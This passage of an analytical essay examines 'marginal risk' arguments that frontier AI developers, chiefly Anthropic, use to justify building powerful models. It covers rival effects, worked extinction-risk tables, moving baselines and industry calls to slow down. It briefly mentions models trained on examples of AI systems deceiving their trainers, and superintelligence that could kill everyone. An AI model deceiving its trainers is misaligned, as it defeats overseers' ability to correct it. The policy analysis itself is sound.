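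This doesn't mean that Anthropic used the formal procedure for marginal risk analysis. That procedure applies only if the company judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and uses the comparison to justify going ahead. A company that rates its own risks as low can defend itself without mentioning its rivals. That defence depends on what "low" means, and thezvi doubts that any strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium".

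Most of the benefits Anthropic claims are the kind that the safer-actor claim depends on. They include strong safeguards, research on the character of its models, openness about risks, support for some safety laws, and the delayed release of one powerful model. The reviewer thinks these have some value, but that the company can't be objective about whether they outweigh the harm of advancing the technology. The trust could have asked for an external review of the report but had not.

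The same report contains reasons to doubt Anthropic's estimate of its own safety. For almost a year, filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic also discovered that it had again trained several models on examples of AI systems deceiving their trainers, despite having tried to exclude those examples. These failures do not show that its rivals are safer. A company that publishes its mistakes will look worse than one that hides them or never finds them, so developers are hard to compare even in good faith. But a developer that relies on the claim that it is safer than its replacement has to know its own risk, and these failures went unnoticed for a long time.

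Anthropic also discusses how its work speeds up other developers. They copy its models by training their own on the outputs, use its AI system Claude in their research, and learn from ideas that spread out of the company. Its commercial success also attracts investment to the whole field. thezvi adds that competitors push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

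The simple formula for marginal risk leaves these effects out. If a developer's entry raises the risk from each of three rivals from 2% to 2.5%, their combined risk rises from 5.88% to 7.31%. The developer is then responsible for about 1.4 percentage points of risk, before counting any from its own models. Anyone who cites the danger from others has to subtract the part they caused.

### Working for a company that should not have this power

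People who think the risk is very high can still decide to take part in AI development. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic. He estimated at least a 10% chance that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He also held that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He thought only the prospect that others will build the technology anyway could justify a company in trying to build it, but that taking part can still be right.

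Carlsmith's position is more candid than saying a small addition to the risk doesn't matter, because he doesn't deny that the danger is enormous or that Anthropic could bring it about. His position resembles that of the safety engineer who joins the careless laboratory to make its experiment less dangerous.

An argument for joining a company doesn't by itself justify running one. A new employee can't stop Anthropic from training its next model, so he may reasonably take its plans as given and ask what he can improve. The company's leaders choose those plans, so they need the further claim that the world would be more dangerous if Anthropic stopped. If they point to the excellent people who have chosen to work for them, and those people reply that the company will go ahead anyway, neither group has defended the decision to go ahead.

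A critic might say that anyone who takes part is defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, since every developer can reason the same way and all of them will be worse off if they do. An employee can answer that if the others are certain to continue, his refusal won't make them stop. He can work inside the company and still support laws or agreements that would stop all of them at once. That reply seems fair as long as his work doesn't make such an agreement harder to reach. It would be less convincing if he had made his company's models more useful and so given its rivals a reason to hurry.

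### What critics object to

Some critics reject the whole idea that other people's conduct can make it acceptable to build dangerous AI. Morning Answer Chicago's *David Krueger on AI* reports an interview with Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public. Its headline calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, an "Insane Thing No One Should Be Doing". If no one should be doing it, the fact that others are doing it doesn't justify joining them.

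A common comparison is with gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Suppose a laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, and it then discovers that another laboratory is just as careless. Hardly anyone would think that this made the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

The example is good, but judging a laboratory only by the risk it adds leads to the same conclusion. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21.4% chance between them. The second adds 10 percentage points, almost as much as it would add if it were alone. The comparison therefore refutes the claim that the danger is already there, but it doesn't address the claim that someone worse would take the laboratory's place. It would address that claim only if the two laboratories were competing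 for the same building.

Defenders of Anthropic make a similar point. They say that people work on advanced AI because they think they are improving the odds of a good future, and that hardly anyone's reason is that their own addition to the risk is small. The critics answer that they object to "marginal risk" becoming an official concept in company policies, where it can justify risks that nobody would accept if considered alone, and not to anyone's private reasons. Both may be right. Anthropic's stated reason for changing its policy was a safer-actor claim, but its definition of marginal risk analysis requires only that its own risks be "relatively lower", and a company could meet that requirement without showing that it makes anyone safer.

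Another objection is that if the total risk of extinction is unacceptable, one developer's share of it probably is too. Between three and ten companies are at the frontier, depending on how one counts, so an equal share would be between a tenth and a third of the total.

As with the four reckless actors, though, marginal risk can be far smaller than an equal share. Imagine that each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone. Whichever does so first has a 10% chance of having made it safe, and if it is safe, it will prevent any dangerous ones from appearing later. In percentages and percentage points:

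| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance that it kills everyone | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| 2 | 96 | 86.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 89.28 | 2.88 |

The third developer adds 2.88 points, while an equal share would be almost 30. Critics can accept this correction and point out that equal shares are more accurate when the risks are small. They can add that when the risks are this high, even a selfish developer would rather nobody went ahead, so the companies would mainly need a way to trust each other.

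The same example shows how much a safer actor's entry could reduce the risk. If the third developer had a 25% chance of making its system safe, and each developer was equally likely to be first, its entry would reduce the chance of extinction from 86.4% to 84.3%. Any chance above about 19% would bring some reduction. But if its entry made the other two hurry, so that their own chance of success fell from 10% to less than 7%, the benefit would disappear. These figures depend on differences between companies' cultures, which nobody can measure that precisely. The risk is also appalling whether or not the third developer enters, and a developer that thought the scenario realistic would have more reason to prevent the race than to work out its best place in it.

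### Small steps and a moving baseline

Critics also object that a company can pass any test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps. Suppose the rule is that a new model may carry at most one percentage point more risk than the most dangerous model already in use. A model with a 5% risk fails if the existing ones carry 1%. But if the company releases models with risks of 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, one after another, each passes, and the company still releases a model with a 5% risk, perhaps just as soon.

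In the example of the hundred laboratories, a limit on marginal risk failed because so many of them used it. Here the limit can fail even with a single company, because each release becomes part of the baseline for that company's next one. The problem gets worse with more companies. If ten companies each raise the total risk by one point a month, it rises by about ten points a month, and each company can say that it added only one.

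In *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), Jide Alaga and Michael Chen distinguish the baselines that developers use and examine the problem of a shifting baseline. A new model may add little to what people can do with the latest models but a great deal to what they could do without them. If each developer compares its model with the latest ones, the accepted level of risk can keep rising without anyone having decided to accept the level it finally reaches.

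A fixed baseline would prevent this, but it could also keep useless restrictions in place. Suppose a company compares every model with the world of 2023, and a rival then makes a dangerous capability freely available. The company would have to keep restricting its own model, somewhat to its customers' detriment, even if the restrictions no longer protected anybody. A compromise would be to include rivals' releases in the baseline, but never the company's own, and to limit how much total risk may rise in a year. Somebody would then have to divide the allowed increase among the companies, which no company can do for the others.

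Developers can also change their commitments. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed one of a developer's thresholds but seemed harmless, the developer would find a way to modify the threshold or ignore it. This would not necessarily be dishonest, since early thresholds were often badly drawn. But a threshold that moves whenever a model reaches it has the same effect as a baseline that moves with every release.

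### If the others might stop

The argument from rivals assumes that rivals will not stop, but in September 2026 some of them said publicly that they wanted to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators, the news agency ANI reported that month. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

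Anthropic (2026) has since set itself two related goals. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators. It also plans, by 15 January 2027, either to publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or to explain why it decided not to. The company thinks AI systems might be able to automate large areas of research as soon as early 2027, so speed itself could become a danger.

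These statements don't show that anyone will stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would also like the others to slow down, and can call for a general slowdown without giving anything up. But if the developers mean what they say, their situation is closer to a stag hunt, where each one's decision to stop depends largely on how sure it is that the others will too. In the earlier example, a developer with one rival needed to be 67% sure that the rival would stop. If it had three rivals and needed to be 67% sure that all of them would stop, each would have to be about 88% likely to do so, and a speech by a rival's chief executive doesn't justify that much confidence.

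Embedded evaluators might help, because they could tell a developer whether its rivals were keeping their word. They would do better not to reveal how close a rival is to the next breakthrough, since that knowledge can increase the danger in the race model.

The calls also make it harder to describe the risks from rivals as unavoidable. If a developer's main competitor has said it wants to slow down, and the developer still justifies its own work by saying the competitor will continue, it should be able to say what it has offered the competitor and how the competitor replied. It may have a good answer, since some competitors have made no such statement and others are in countries that an American agreement would not bind. Anthropic wants rules that don't unnecessarily slow the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies. But a developer that relies on such competitors to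 justify its work has to show that they are close enough and dangerous enough.

A partial slowdown would weaken the argument further. If one of the three developers in the table stopped, the contribution of each remaining developer would rise from 2.88 to 14.4 percentage points. A developer that has defended itself by saying it adds little risk would therefore have to reconsider as soon as one rival stopped.
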